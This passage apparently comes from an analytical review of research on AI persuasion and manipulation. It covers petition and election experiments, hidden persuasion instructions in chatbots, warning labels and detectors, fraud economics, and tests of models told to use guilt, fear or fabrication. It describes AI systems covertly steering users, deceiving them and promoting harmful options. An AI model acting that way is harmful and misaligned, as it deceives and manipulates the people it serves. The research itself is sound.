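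AI can also get people to act in public. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The increase came mostly from people who already supported the cause, and getting supporters to act is easier than converting opponents.

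*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the AI's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves. The team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. The effect was more than ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which voters had probably thought less about.

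Older studies found weaker effects. Hölbling and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Individual results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average therefore doesn't contradict the 2026 results, which come from newer models in live conversation.

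### Captive listeners and scarce attention

The sceptics' first reason is that paid participants have to listen, while people outside a study can end the conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that participants volunteer for long conversations full of information and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting to know a general-purpose chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an unmodified version. At the end, some of the people with the unmodified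 version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of hidden arguments. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by one point, which could be chance.

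Lack of exposure explains only part of this gap. The average effect of the secret instructions equals the share of people they reached multiplied by the effect on those people. The instructions raised the share who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about

0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18,

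which is five times what Velez and colleagues observed. Dividing the observed effect by 0.51 gives only about 0.07 for the people the arguments reached. A passing remark is a weak form of argument. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to 54 words in a typical hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The experiment favored the AI in some ways. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news and suggested topics when too few openings arose. But they changed only the chatbot's written instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. Vargiu and Nai describe an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in which such training made models up to 50% more persuasive. A 50% improvement would raise the effect from 0.034 to only about 0.05. A company could also make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but even the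 restrained version made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it.

The second reason is that attention is scarce. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Simon cites an estimate that AI costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Although AI produces arguments almost for free, it therefore cuts the total cost by only about a quarter to a half.

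According to Tadepalli, one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its AI text messages. If all of them had a full conversation and moved 21 percentage points, as people did in Velez's open conversation, the campaign would gain about 0.36 points (1.7% × 21), or fewer than four votes for every thousand people it texted. It would probably gain less, since people hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income.

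A company whose chatbot people already consult has less trouble getting their attention, but they rarely consult it about politics. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Companion apps have little trouble getting attention, because their users come back to talk about themselves and some grow attached. The argument that attention is scarce therefore does little to show that these apps are harmless.

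### Rival messages and fading effects

The third reason is that rivals also try to persuade the same people. Vargiu and Nai note that voters outside experiments hear many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them. In Lin's experiments the AI moved people towards either candidate, so two campaigns that reached the same voters with equally good AI might largely cancel each other out.

This depends on equal access to voters and to AI. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues worry that a company supplying both campaigns could decide which positions its model will argue for. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that rival AIs may be unable to catch each other's lies, especially if one of them influences most of what a person reads. People may not catch the lies either. In the debater study, the share of false claims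 in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

Competition also protects people only where there is a competitor. An election has at least two sides, but an accounts clerk reading a forged email hears only from the fraudster, and a blackmail victim gets no competing offer.

The fourth reason is that the effects fade. The debater study contacted its participants again in September 2026, and Lin's team did so after a month. Velez's team followed up a smaller test, in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. They had told the chatbot to speak well of social media to some of the participants.

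| What the AI tried to change | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views on social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
| Support for a presidential candidate (Vargiu and Nai) | 2 to 3 points | About a third of that after a month |
| Views on British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
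| Donations from a £1 bonus (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 21p | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |

The decline is steep, although the human persuaders did worse, with their effect falling from 7.3 points to 0.4. But fading matters only if the influencer needs people to stay persuaded. Someone who signs a petition, transfers money or casts a vote has already acted, even if they change their mind the next day. An influencer can also time the conversation for the day before an election.

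Velez's experiment gives little support for the idea that repetition could make up for fading. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden arguments grew over the eight weeks. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for such arguments received more than twice as many as the bottom third, but their views shifted no further. The experiment is also the closest anyone has come to testing whether small hidden influences add up in one person, although it repeated one kind of influence rather than combining several.

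### The missing evidence outside experiments

Finally, Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies can all buy a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign propaganda has done no better. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for covert influence, none of the five operations scored above two on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

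The election result is weaker evidence than it looks. The spending went on advertisements made with AI, whereas the experiments found large effects for conversations. Many things decide a national election, and Republicans might have lost by more without the spending. The propaganda record is better evidence, because those operations had good reason to use whatever worked. But OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

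Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and in October 2026 placed AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) adds an argument from the labour market. Programmers took up AI very quickly once it could do much of their work. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted it no faster than other office-based industries, which is surprising if it outperforms their staff. This would be less surprising if much of a salesperson's job is finding customers and keeping their trust over years, since a 14-minute conversation with a stranger doesn't test those skills.

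Linch also discusses one well-known exception. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran an experiment with AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts seem to have changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's human users. Some posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The experiment took place outside a laboratory and relied on trickery. It still fits the sceptics' account in one respect, because members of that forum had already agreed to listen.

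The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists other real uses, such as false identities for job applicants and recruitment by extremist groups. As the institute acknowledges, such reports show people are trying to use AI this way, but not how well it works.

Linch's scepticism covers only present systems. The December essay ranks superhuman persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about, and says AI could reach that level soon. None of the five reasons rules this out. People's attention may also become easier to get as they hand more of their daily decisions to AI.

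### What the experiments show about each category

Most of these experiments measure the effect of argument, which is closer to rational persuasion than to any of the three threats. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared different versions of AI conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without any instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one instructed to persuade. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments lowered belief far less. A large effect in such a study may therefore mean that people heard good reasons.

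The evidence on subconscious influence comes mainly from Velez's experiment. Participants could read every argument the chatbot made about basic income, but nobody told them it had instructions to make those arguments. The experiment therefore tested a hidden aim, but not the order of options, preselected buttons or slanted summaries. Nobody searched through thousands of variations to find the most effective ones, either.

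The trickery in the experiments consisted of false claims. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the most persuasive chatbots gave the most information and the most misinformation. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, told the magazine, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." True and false claims were about equally persuasive in the debater study, which supports his view. That is hardly reassuring, because a liar can invent as many claims as he needs. Gausen reports that AI also beat humans in the AI Security Institute's tests of deception. But none of the debating, petition or election experiments had an AI impersonate someone the participant knew and ask for a large sum of money.

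Overt manipulation has had the weakest test. The petition study's second experiment compared eight strategies, including stirring up emotion, building from small commitments to larger ones, and getting people to imagine how much they would regret not signing. All eight raised signing, by 16 to 24 percentage points. Facts about the issue gained the fewest signatures, and a mixture of all the strategies gained the most. Some of these tactics resemble mild pressure, but the AI had no leverage over participants, who could refuse without losing anything.

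Sceptics can add that many famous pressure tactics are weak even when people use them. Getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one correlates with compliance at only about 0.15 to 0.17, so it explains 2 to 3% of the variation. A 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that starting with an outrageous request, so that the real one seems modest, gets people to say yes but has no significant effect on whether they do what they agreed to. The evidence for conformity and obedience is much stronger, but both depend on people whose disapproval matters to the target. These limits don't apply to threats, which work whether or not the victim cares what the extortionist thinks.

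### Fraud as a counterexample

The main evidence against the view that every kind of manipulation is overrated is the billions of dollars that Americans lose to online fraud each year. Neither Simon nor Tadepalli explicitly takes that view. Simon distinguishes persuasion from manipulation and names scams as a danger, while Tadepalli considers only political and social media persuasion. Their arguments are reasonable within those limits, but most of them fail when applied to fraud.

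Scarce attention hinders election campaigns more than fraud, because a campaign has to influence many voters slightly, while a fraudster can profit by influencing a few people a lot. A campaign whose messages get a 1.7% response has more or less failed, but a fraudster who sends a million messages at the same rate gets 17,000 replies. If one in a hundred of the people who replied lost $1,000, the fraudster would take $170,000. The one-in-a-hundred rate and the $1,000 loss are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them.

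The other reasons are no stronger. A victim who realises the truth a week later has usually lost the money already. Nobody contradicts the deception unless a bank or a relative steps in, and the victims listened without being paid to.

The sceptics' best reply is that trickery can be a grave threat while AI's part in it is overrated, since complaints that mention AI account for only about 4% of the losses Americans report to the FBI. This claim is much narrower than the one they make about politics, and it assumes that victims can tell whether AI was involved.

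### Could the influence be going undetected?

A lack of evidence is informative only if evidence would probably have turned up. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let *m* be the chance that investigators would have found nothing even if a harmful influence existed, and assume that they would certainly find nothing if it didn't. Then

odds after finding nothing = *m* × odds before.

If investigators would miss a large wave of AI fraud only one time in ten, finding none should cut the odds that it exists by 90%. If they would miss a slight political slant in a chatbot's answers nine times in ten, finding none should cut the odds that it exists by only 10%.

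*m* is often fairly low for trickery and overt manipulation, because most victims eventually find out, but it could be very high for subconscious influence. For example, polls that are off by four points can't show whether a chatbot swayed one voter in a hundred.

People do notice crude attempts at manipulation. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and this soon made the news. A subtler slant would take longer to find, but Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot's hidden persuasion has to appear in what it writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions every month and compare the answers. In their experiment, the confidence interval for the effect reached only 0.07 standard deviations, which also limits how much restrained persuasion could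 achieve unnoticed.

A personalised feed is harder to check this way because each user may see something different. So the lack of scandals about such influence is only weak evidence that it is harmless, though it is not evidence that the influence works.

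## Does noticing an influence protect people from it?

An investigator who finds a slant in a chatbot's answers can warn its users, but the warning only helps if people who know about an influence resist it better than people who don't. The ranking of the three categories depends on the same assumption. Subconscious influence is ranked worst because its targets never notice it, and overt manipulation is ranked mildest because its targets always do.

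People can notice three things about an AI that is steering them: that it is an AI, that it is trying to change their mind, and which tactic it is using. A shopper who asks a chatbot to recommend a book knows she is talking to a machine, but she may not know that a publisher paid for the recommendation. Even if she does, she may not notice that the chatbot complimented her taste as part of the sales pitch. Researchers have tested warnings about all three.

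### Knowing that an AI is speaking

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

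A label didn't protect people in live conversation either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that used facts and evidence to argue for a policy and had instructions to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

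Both experiments used policy arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on who makes them. Knowing who is speaking should matter more when the target is relying on the speaker's identity. For example, a victim of romance fraud who learns that software wrote the messages also learns that the admirer doesn't exist. Neither experiment tested a situation like this.

### Knowing that it is trying to persuade

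A third group in the same study saw the AI label and a card that quoted the bot's instructions: the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, reported arguing against the bot more, and rated it about five points colder. They did not become significantly angrier or leave the conversation sooner.

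This warning therefore improved recognition and also reduced the change in people's views. It is less clear which part of the card caused these effects. The researchers had told everyone that the bot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people without the card had some idea of its purpose. The instruction to hide the goal may have put people off more than the goal itself did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which an earlier study had found strong persuasion. They warn that the card's effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

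A milder notice gave people much less protection in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue, after randomly selecting a fifth of the books to promote. People chose a promoted book 61.2% of the time when an AI agent helped them, compared with 22.4% when they used an ordinary search engine. Adding "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the AI's influence. When the researchers told the AI to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected the promotion.

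One possible reason for the difference is that a "Sponsored" label describes the product, whereas the card described the adviser. Shoppers are used to paid placement and may reasonably want a sponsored book anyway. They have less experience with an assistant that picks its arguments to sell them a particular book.

### Knowing which tactic it is using

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that reads a conversation as it happens and shows a cartoon dog that barks when a reply looks manipulative. In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the chatbot flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed to have human experiences, slipped in a topic they hadn't raised, or encouraged something harmful.

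The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The last two groups got live warnings with the name of the suspected tactic and a request to reconsider. One could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Help that participants received | Manipulative suggestions they followed | Manipulative messages they flagged |
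| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warnings reduced compliance significantly. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot praised the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings. The briefings may have worked too, since compliance in those groups was only about six points higher than with dismissible warnings, but groups of 30 are too small to be sure.

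None of the interventions significantly improved recognition. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged one that was. This is weak evidence that they failed to recognise the tactics, because people have little reason to flag a message that has just triggered a warning. It is harder to explain why people with dismissible warnings, who saw about 13 each, later rated manipulation as no more present in the conversation than people who saw none. They may have doubted the warnings but still looked at the suggestions more carefully.

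The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gave people more information and had a larger effect. In this experiment, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a subject such as managing money, and the AI secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden incentive behind it.

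People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale without the warning interface, and 3.3 points with it. People who had the interface also rated the advice as more biased and were less inclined to believe that the AI had good intentions (3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0). However, they rarely confronted the AI. Fewer than 5% of their messages challenged its motives, and about 40% showed no resistance.

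The interface revealed the AI's hidden aims along with its tactics, so the experiment can't show that naming the tactics protects people any more than revealing the aims alone. The tags also came from the AI's own plan for each reply, which a real manipulator would not disclose. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two people agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them.

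### Feeling influenced and changing anyway

People sometimes notice an influence without being warned about it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and it used the same evidence with everyone. For half the participants, it also tied its arguments to details such as their job, income, household and values.

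This personalisation raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. People noticed it. They rated the AI 5.6 out of 7 for tailoring its advice to them, compared with 3.4 without personalisation. They also felt more influenced (5.20 compared with 4.46), but they did not rate the AI as significantly more or less trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Matching the AI's conversational style to their personality had no reliable effect on their decisions.

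Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising influence is not the same as resisting it. Their results support that but don't show that recognition gave no protection. Testing that would require a comparison with people who received personalised arguments without noticing the personalisation, and who might have changed their rankings even more. Participants also rated the AI's influence after re-ranking the companies, and anyone who has just changed a ranking has good reason to say that something influenced them. The three companies were comparably good investments and nobody put in any money, so participants had little reason to resist.

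Similarly, in an earlier shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, participants who recognized that an assistant was steering them still often picked the product it promoted.

People can also misjudge the effect of something they plainly see. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon. For each product, participants read the description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative. Participants rated the product after each step, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed the rating.

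Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary moved their ratings further than the reviews did in about 27 to 28% of cases. Summaries had much more influence when they came first, which is where Amazon and Google usually put them. Reviews had about the same influence in either position.

The comparison between helpfulness and influence was exploratory, and the two are not quite the same. Someone might form an opinion from the summary but find the reviews more helpful because they support it with detail. In about two-thirds of cases, people ranked the more influential source as more helpful. Even so, someone who says they ignore AI summaries may be wrong, and a label that makes them more sceptical of AI would not correct that mistake, because they are already sceptical.

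### Warnings and honest advice

In most of these experiments, a warning would look like a success even if it made people ignore good advice as well as bad. Neither AI Watchdog nor the tactic-naming interface was tested with an honest adviser. The chatbot in the AI Watchdog experiment gave ordinary help in 18 of its 28 replies, but the compliance figures cover only the manipulative suggestions.

There are some signs of drawbacks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's bot argued from facts and evidence, so the card that halved its effect may have led people to discount some good reasons. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people became less confident that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart, and their confidence fell further if they had seen the warnings. The researchers had told both groups about the manipulation before measuring this, so the warnings caused at most part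 of the fall.

False alarms would make the problem worse. Among people with dismissible warnings, the dog barked at about 9 of the 10 replies that the researchers had scripted as manipulative and at about 4 of the 18 others. In ordinary use, manipulation would probably be rarer. If one reply in ten were manipulative, the same rates would give, for every hundred replies,

0.87 × 10 ≈ 9 correct alarms and 0.23 × 90 ≈ 21 false ones.

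About seven alarms in ten would then be false. People might learn to ignore the dog, or might start to reject good suggestions.

Research on misinformation is more encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 people, which found that teaching people about manipulative techniques in advance made them better at telling reliable content from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. Most of this research used static material such as social media posts, so it may not apply to a long conversation that mixes help with manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies in which training helped people spot emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only if they also got a reminder to think about accuracy.

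### Exposing a trick, a hidden influence and a threat

Exposure should work best against trickery, because it removes the false belief that the trick depends on. If the accounts clerk learns that the finance director did not send the email, she no longer has a reason to pay. None of the warning experiments tested this with an impostor or a request for money. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* comes closest, since its AI posed as a sincere adviser and lost most of its influence once people learned of its agenda. The experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues on a consistently wrong assistant also support the inference, since students who found out that it had misled them were much less likely to give up a correct answer for its wrong one.

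A false claim may keep influencing people after they learn it is false. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports of a warehouse fire that first mentioned flammable materials in a closet and later said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the materials to explain the fire. Noticing a deception helps a clerk who only has to decide whether to pay more than it helps someone who has spent months forming opinions based on a false story.

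Pointing out a subconscious influence does not necessarily stop it. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a form about hypothetical end-of-life care had a preselected option that might affect their choice, but it still affected what they chose. Rahman and colleagues cite a similar result for AI, in which warnings about a biased writing assistant did not eliminate its effect on users' attitudes. People did better with the hotel choice in the AI Watchdog experiment, probably because they could compare prices and ratings once the dog had made them suspicious. Someone who learns that a summary has swayed her can't check it this way, so she can't tell how far to correct her opinion. A note saying that "approve" is already selected may therefore not help the clerk much, and a screen with no preselected option may help more.

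A threat works even on people who have noticed it, because labelling it as blackmail doesn't change what happens if they refuse or comply. This is an inference from how threats work, and none of these experiments tested it, because none of the AIs had leverage over the participants. Solomon Asch's line-matching experiments offer some indirect support, since many participants seem to have known the right answer and still given the wrong one aloud. In a pilot study for the tactic-naming interface, the AI was often so blatant that people recognised the manipulation unaided and then had little interest in the explanations. The pilot had only 12 participants, and the researchers did not report how much the participants' beliefs changed.

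Disclosing an influence can increase the pressure to go along with it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a 2013 paper by Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it now looked like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

Information helps against a threat if it changes what the target expects to happen, for instance if she learns that the blackmailer has no pictures or will probably demand more. Noticing weak pressure can also be enough to resist it. Needy messages from companion apps, for example, made some users more inclined to leave. But seeing a credible threat clearly doesn't protect the victim, so being visible is no reason to rank overt manipulation as the mildest of the three.

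## Does AI make manipulation stronger or only cheaper?

Noticing an influence only partly protects people, so the risk to them also depends on how many attempts reach them and how often those attempts succeed. AI could increase either. It makes manipulation stronger if each attempt becomes more likely to work on the same person, and cheaper if the same money buys more attempts. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content more than from the persuasiveness of any one message.

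### When an attempt pays

Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* what the manipulator gains from a success, and *a* the cost of making the attempt. On average, an attempt pays when

*s* × *G* > *a*.

A hypothetical fraudster researches people and writes each of them a personal email. Each email costs him €20 in labour, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success brings in €5,000. He earns €5 per email on average, so he loses €15 on each and gives up. Then software cuts his cost to €0.20 per email, while its emails are exactly as convincing as his. He now makes an average of €4.80 on each. With €2,000 he can send 10,000 emails instead of 100 and can expect ten victims, where before he had about a one-in-ten chance of finding any. If the cost had stayed at €20, the success rate would have had to more than quadruple for the fraud to become profitable.

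The lower cost also makes people with small savings worth attacking. If one email in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who spent €20 per email had to take more than €20,000 from each victim to make a profit. At €0.20 per email, anything over €200 is enough.

A hundredfold fall in cost is realistic only for work that software can do. In the campaign estimate that Simon cites, the saving is far smaller because reaching voters still costs money. A fraudster also has to pay for bank accounts and for people willing to move the money, which reduces *G* no matter how cheap the emails become.

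### Data, trust and leverage

For a company that already has an audience, the cost of each attempt hardly limits subconscious influence. Moving a button costs the same whether a thousand people see it or ten million, so the difficulty is finding out which change works.

Suppose 5% of an online shop's visitors buy something, and a new layout would raise this to 5.1%. With ten million visitors and a profit of €2 per sale, the new layout would earn the shop an extra €20,000. But the shop would need to show each version to about 750,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A language model can write a thousand layouts in an afternoon, but it can't supply the visitors needed to test them, so the advantage goes to companies that can record how huge numbers of people react.

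Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much records of past conversations help a model persuade, although they studied open political argument and not hidden influence. They trained a "reward model" on 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to change someone's view, along with how much that view changed. The reward model predicted which reply would change a person's view most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one.

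This raised the effect of freely downloadable models by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. A small model went from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations, without predicting anyone's reaction, made no significant difference.

A manipulator without such records could ask a language model to guess how people will react. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave four models conversation transcripts and asked how far each person's belief had moved. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.4 to 0.5, which accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation. A model's guesses can therefore replace some of the missing data, but not most of it.

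Trickery is limited by people's trust. In the invented example, the fraudster keeps making money until his success rate falls below one in 25,000. If his rivals bought the same software, they would all keep sending emails until people were suspicious enough to bring the success rate down to about that level. The number of victims would then rise much less than the number of emails. This would hurt honest senders too, because people would also ignore their emails.

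This limit doesn't apply to an assistant that many people already rely on, because whoever controls it doesn't have to win each target's trust separately. In the experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, students who never learned the correct answers followed a consistently wrong assistant about as often as a reliable one.

Overt manipulation needs leverage. If the target has nothing to fear or gain from the sender, *s* is close to zero and a lower cost changes little. AI helps mainly by finding leverage, as it did for the criminal who used Claude Code to sort the stolen files of at least 17 organisations.

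Anyone who receives a threat can also report it to the police. If one threat in 1,000 leads to an arrest, and the extortionist would pay €100,000 to avoid one, the risk of arrest adds €100 to the expected cost of each threat. That is far more than the cost of writing the threat, and AI reduces it only if it makes the extortionist harder to trace. The maker of a companion app faces no such cost when its chatbot makes users feel guilty for leaving. The company has some leverage over every user who has grown attached, and sending another message costs it almost nothing.

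### What makes an AI more persuasive

The levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the largest source of evidence on strength, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Some instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Campaigners have long been able to talk to voters one at a time, but paying people to hold millions of conversations is very expensive. AI can therefore make a campaign stronger just by making conversation, its most persuasive format, affordable.

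The researchers then compared several ways of making the conversations more effective.

| What changed | Extra movement in people's views |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| A reward model choosing the replies of freely downloadable models | 2.3 points |
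| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Information about the individual | 0.4 points |

The AI was usually more persuasive when it gave more facts. Each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points of extra movement in opinion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between the study's conditions. Instructing the AI to use information worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. This fits the later contest with debaters and canvassers, in which the AI lost its lead over debaters once it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Much of the AI's strength in argument seems to come from producing relevant claims quickly, so here too it is stronger partly because it needs less time and effort.

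The extra claims were less reliable. Across the study, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move views by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them false. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

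The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models run out of reliable facts as they make more claims. Someone who asks a model only to be persuasive may therefore get some trickery as well, even if the falsehoods don't make it more persuasive.

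### Do manipulative tactics add anything?

In nine studies that Google DeepMind released in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether an AI becomes more effective when it has instructions to manipulate. The studies covered public policy, investment and health in Britain, the United States and India. A third of the 10,101 participants read cards that favoured one side of a policy, one of two investment funds or one of two invented food supplements. The rest discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret instruction to promote one side. In half of these conversations, the model's instructions also called for tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, while in the other half they forbade deception.

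The AI did best on investments. Both versions of the AI were more likely than the cards to strengthen people's preferences, reverse them, and get people to stake part of a small bonus on their choice. On policy, both versions changed more views than the cards did and got more people to promise to sign a petition, but they did not significantly increase donations.

The AI was weakest on health, where neither version significantly changed what people did. The version without tactics was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's preferences. The health cards may have been harder to beat, since they quoted reviews from supposed focus groups and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health, possibly because of its safety training.

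Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country is a poor guide to results in another. DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), adds that people's behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict their behaviour outside them.

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% without those instructions. But the more manipulative version was no better at changing people's views on policy or gaining signatures. On other subjects it had some advantage, such as in getting people to switch to the other supplement.

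Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups was associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and appeals to guilt may look ineffective because the model used them on people who were already resisting.

In Sabour's trial with 233 people, psychological tactics likewise did not make an AI adviser more effective at its hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. Participants faced imaginary decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an overpriced product or blaming oneself for a quarrel. They rated the options before and after consulting their adviser, and some had a neutral adviser for comparison.

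| Adviser | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful response to a conflict | Switched to the best purchase | Switched to the best response to a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
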